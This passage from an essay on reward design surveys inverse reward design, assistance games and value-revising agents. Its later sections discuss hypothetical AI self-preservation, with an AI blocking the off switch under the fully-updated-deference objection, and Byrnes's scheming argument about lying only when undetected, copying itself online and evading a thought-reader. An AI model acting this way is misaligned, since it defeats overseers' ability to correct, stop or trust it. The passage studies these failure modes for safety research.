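The method has little to offer when designers misjudge a situation they did consider. If the designers of the tidying robot tested it only in flats with rubbish on the floor, it would be unsure about train sets and could leave them alone. If they tested it among train sets and still scored bare floor, the robot would take that as evidence that they wanted the trains packed away. The model also assumes a simple pattern of errors, and the experiments used no human designers, whose mistakes may be systematic. (Most of the people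 who wrote rewards for the hungry-thirsty task made the same kind of mistake.)

Rob's features, prior, β and record of where Alice tested all stay fixed, and any of them could be wrong. If Rob receives the terrain as red, green and blue colour values, there may be no set of weights on those three numbers that comes close to what Alice wants, in which case no amount of inference will find one. If the record wrongly lists lava among the things she tested, Rob will treat the 0 she gave lava as deliberate.

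### Asking questions and doubting the score

Later work mostly tried to get more information from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment, which is easier than finding a single reward that works everywhere, and treats them all as evidence about one true objective. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) asks the designer to choose between rewards, including pairs in which neither is right, and learns from each choice. In tests where a simulated person answered the questions, it identified the true reward better than the original method. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) looks for actions whose reward varies little across the plausible weights.

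*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a version for non-experts. The person first breaks the task into basic objectives and proxies for them, such as minutes of travel and patches of lawn crossed. The method selects a set of these as reward terms. The person then states preferences between outcomes, and the method rules out any weights that conflict with them. If somebody prefers a ten-minute trip over one patch of lawn to an eight-minute trip over two, avoiding a patch must be worth more than two minutes to them. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights, and the method keeps the whole remaining range instead of guessing a single number. However, the answers can't reveal a term that nobody listed.

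For language models, some researchers have kept the caution and dropped the inference about designers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) scores each answer x by

reward model's score − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the degree of caution. If λ is 1, an answer with a score of 9 and an uncertainty of 4 loses to one with a score of 7 and an uncertainty of 1. The uncertainty should be small for the model's typical answers and large for strange ones, which is where the reward model is least reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly gives less weight to rewards about which both models and people are uncertain. Neither method needs the true objective, but both rely on an estimate of uncertainty, and the system may be confidently wrong. An answer that earns an undeserved 9 with an uncertainty of 0.5 still wins.

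### Assistance games

A robot can learn more from working with a person than from reading a function once. In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows its details. At each step t they both receive

R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)

where sₜ is the state, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and θ ("theta") describes what the person wants. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and learns from what the person does. Because its reward depends on θ and not on anyone's rating, it gains nothing by fooling the person into a good rating. It also has a reason to ask questions.

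For years, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in the block-building game Minecraft. The assistant has to help a person build a house without seeing the person's plan, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct action earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

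PPO, the method that trained the key collector, produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Most early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned not to guess. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant to predict the person's actions and the rewards separately, and to use these predictions to search for good moves. They tested both with a simulated person:

| | Share of the house finished | Actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
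|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the basic PPO assistant | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

The new assistant also reduced the work for real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It once built the walls too high. When the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

Assistance games are still hard to solve in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that methods that work well in practice had not been proven optimal, and it proposes learning rules for a subclass based on communication.

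The assistant also needs a model of how people behave, and it can misread anyone who behaves differently from that model. The list of possible goals is fixed too, and in the Minecraft case every goal on it is a finished structure. If a player enjoys laying the blocks and would rather do it alone, the assistant will keep helping, because that goal isn't on the list.

### What happens when the agent has finished learning

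Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley research centre that champions assistance games, hopes that uncertainty about what people want will also make an agent willing to let them switch it off. In one of his examples, an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its owner. It believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking straight away is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, she refuses whenever the value is negative. She accepts the other 60% of the time, when the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Letting her switch the assistant off helps in the same way, because she can stop the bad plans.

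Asking helps only because the assistant is uncertain. If it becomes sure that the hotel is worth 30 to her, asking gains nothing. If she also refuses good offers by mistake one time in ten, asking yields only 27 on average, and the assistant does better by going ahead without asking.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* bases an objection on this. In a version from Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when its programmers run for the off switch, it concludes that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples. If the right product would score 100, a half-and-half mixture of the two 50, and whatever people would do by themselves 60, then being switched off is better than making the mixture.

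But the AI can also stop people from reaching the switch, find out which product they want, and then score 100. An AI that expects to learn this later therefore has a reason to resist now. The objection matters most if people want neither paperclips nor staples, because the AI will then become certain of something false and lose the uncertainty that was meant to keep it under control.

One possible fix is to make the AI believe that it can't learn the true goal by watching people. Arbital argues that this belief would also remove the AI's reason to prefer being switched off. The AI has that preference only because it expects people to act on the true goal, and if their actions reflect that goal, it can learn from them.

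According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell replied that an agent which starts with a weak prior and gradually converges would still allow people to switch it off. He also rejected the complaint that designers have only moved the problem from writing down human values to writing down a rule for learning them. Nobody can find the square root of a trillion-digit number by guessing, but a person can write a program that calculates it and prove the program correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, but replied that if the rule leads to the wrong values, it doesn't help that the AI learned them from people.

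Other defenders of uncertainty point out that the objection assumes a bad prior. If the AI gives some probability to what people really want, and interprets the evidence correctly, it will end up sure of the right thing. It would then resist being switched off only when that would be a mistake by people's own standards. This seems right, so the dispute is about whether anyone can write such a prior and such a rule for reading human behaviour, given that people don't have tidy utility functions and sometimes act against their own interests. Still, the reply offers little reassurance to someone trying to switch the AI off, because an AI that has correctly learned what people want and one that has settled on red paperclips would be equally confident, and both would refuse.

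### Simulated creatures that change their own rewards

All these methods assume there is a true objective for the agent to find. Richard Bailey's *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* describes creatures whose rewards change without one. The creatures, called Ents, live in a simulated ecosystem where they eat plants, reproduce and collect coins. Each Ent inherits a number for how rewarding each activity is. At the start, the reward is 0.3 for each unit of food, 1 for each child and 0.3 for each coin. The coins are useless, and collecting them takes time away from eating and breeding.

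Bailey's algorithm, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), changes the numbers when an Ent becomes a mother:

1. The mother compares the reward she has collected from each activity with the amount she inherited as normal for her age.
2. If she has collected more than expected, her child inherits a slightly higher reward for that activity and a higher expectation.
3. If she has collected less, both numbers go down.

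By itself, this would make each family more extreme. An Ent that collects a lot of coins has children who like coins even more. But those children spend their lives collecting coins and leave fewer descendants than Ents that neglect coins, so the population loses interest in coins over the generations. Ackley and Littman's creatures relied on random mutations for this kind of change, whereas RULE lets a mother's experience influence its direction.

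Bailey tested the algorithm by steadily increasing the supply of coins. At a constant rate of 50 or more every ten seconds, populations that could not adapt always died out. The experiment began with 10 and went far beyond that level, at a slower or a faster pace:

| What could change | Populations that survived, slower increase | Populations that survived, faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
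| Behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With fixed rewards, learning delayed extinction but never prevented it. When rewards could change, the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 in the surviving populations. Also allowing changes to the genes, which control traits like body size, made the populations more fragile when coins increased quickly.

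In another test, Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that gave Ents energy and helped them reproduce. All 12 populations survived, and the reward for vitamins rose to its maximum of 1. When Bailey used "poisons" instead, 9 of 12 populations survived the weaker poison and none of 12 survived the stronger one. Bailey attributes this to how quickly the supply grew, but the stronger poison also grew faster, so the results don't separate the effect of speed from that of strength. In a final test, Ents that had never seen coins or vitamins started with almost no reward for either. They learned to seek the vitamins and ignored the coins.

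The Ents could do this only because Bailey had already put a term for the new objects in their reward function. The list of terms never changes, and neither does the penalty for pain. Rewards also last only if they help the agents survive, which may not be what a designer wants. A population of tidying robots that adapted in this way would keep whatever rewards led to more robots. One result was ambiguous even in the simulation. When coins increased more slowly and genes could change, a huge population of smaller, shorter-lived Ents evolved and eventually collected nearly all the coins. Bailey calls this closer to co-operation between learning and evolution than to reward hacking, but leaves the question open for more complex worlds.

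### Agents that revise their values by reasoning

The researcher Michele Campolo proposes *free agents*, which change their evaluation by thinking. The designer gives such an agent an initial evaluation, which assigns a number to each state of the world. The agent also has a private workspace, something like a person's imagination, where it can store and combine ideas. It learns to use the workspace because doing so helps it get what it values. Eventually, its reasoning can also change what it values, as when someone loses their faith and stops valuing prayer.

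Campolo's reason is that the designer may be wrong about what is good, and an agent that follows a fixed set of moral rules can never notice a mistake in them. A free agent might also be harder to misuse, because its behaviour would depend on many connected beliefs instead of one set of instructions that a criminal could replace. As a rough illustration, Campolo suggests asking a language model what training objective would have made it more ethical, and then training a new model on the answer.

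Byrnes objects that the starting point matters far more than this suggests. Humans often reach similar moral conclusions when they reflect, but they begin with similar brains and feelings, which an AI need not share. As he remembers it, attempts to teach sociopaths to care about others helped them better understand other people's values, and they used this to manipulate people. He also doubts history shows that reasoning reliably leads to better values. People tend to describe changes they approve of as progress, and somebody who valued loyalty above all could describe a world becoming more oppressive in the same way.

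Campolo expects agents with different starting points to converge somewhat, but doesn't know how much and wants experiments to find out. No experiment has yet tested a full free agent, so Byrnes's objection still stands.

The design also has a gap in how the agent judges changes to its own values. If the tidying robot uses its present evaluation to decide whether to stop valuing bare floors, it will reject the change, just as the rock-collecting agent avoided the person who could correct it. To accept the change, it needs some other standard for good reasoning about values. The designer has to supply that standard or set up the training that produces it, and either could be faulty. Critics of the proposal similarly said that it replaces the search for a safe objective with the search for a safe process of forming one.

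### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Byrnes's own proposal changes what the reward function takes as input. In *Reward function design*, he calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on what the agent does and the state of the world. Nearly all rewards researchers use are behaviourist. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce agents that *scheme*, meaning they pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to do serious harm.

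Suppose an AI has 100 chances to lie, and its trainers would catch 90 of the lies. It loses 10 points for each lie they catch and gains 1 point for each lie they miss. An honest AI scores 0, one that always lies scores −890, and one that lies only when it won't get caught scores 10. Better supervision reduces the number of safe lies, but as long as some remain and the AI can recognise them, an AI that looks for them scores highest. Byrnes fears that this habit will grow from small deceptions into something like the AI secretly copying itself onto the internet.

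Byrnes contrasts this with a hypothetical choice of his own. An all-powerful being offers him a button that puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. He would press it. Each day the offer gets worse, until the button destroys a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. Byrnes says that pressing the button would still have consequences for him, because people's brains respond to what they believe and imagine. Someone can feel bad about suffering that they never see, or proud when they picture a friend's approval.

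This requires a reward system that generalises. A brain can have an inborn detector for a large spider in view, but not for every sign that a spider is nearby. If only the sight of the spider felt bad, a person could stop the feeling by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks that part of the brain learns to recognise related thoughts and sends them to the reward system, so that knowing about the spider feels bad too. An AI with a similar system could receive a penalty for planning a lie, even one that nobody would have caught.

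Byrnes considers eight optimistic objections to his argument about scheming and accepts none. One difficulty is that the argument describes where training eventually leads, and real training may not get that far. An AI that has learned to be honest on the 90 risky occasions might be honest on the other 10 from habit, especially if its developers stop training early. It would need to try some undetected lies before training could reward them. Byrnes replies that such habits last only until the agent learns to tell the two kinds of occasion apart, which he expects a capable agent to do. He also limits the argument to systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning, so it applies less clearly to a language model that has learned mainly by imitating human writing.

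Rewarding thoughts has its own problems. Something has to read the thoughts, and training would then favour bad thoughts that the reader misses, just as it favours lies that the trainers miss. Designers would also have to decide which thoughts to reward. Byrnes takes human social instincts as his model because they prove that a reward system can produce kindness. But he says that the same instincts make people mock a stranger's jeans to fit in with their friends, and that the leaders of honour-killing mobs probably see themselves as defenders of morality.

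The thought-reader and the list of approved thoughts are therefore the parts that could be wrong. If the designers freeze the reader, it may stop working when the agent starts thinking in new concepts, as the temperature goal did when de Blanc's agent gave up classical physics. If the reader keeps learning from the agent's thoughts, the agent can influence what the reader learns.
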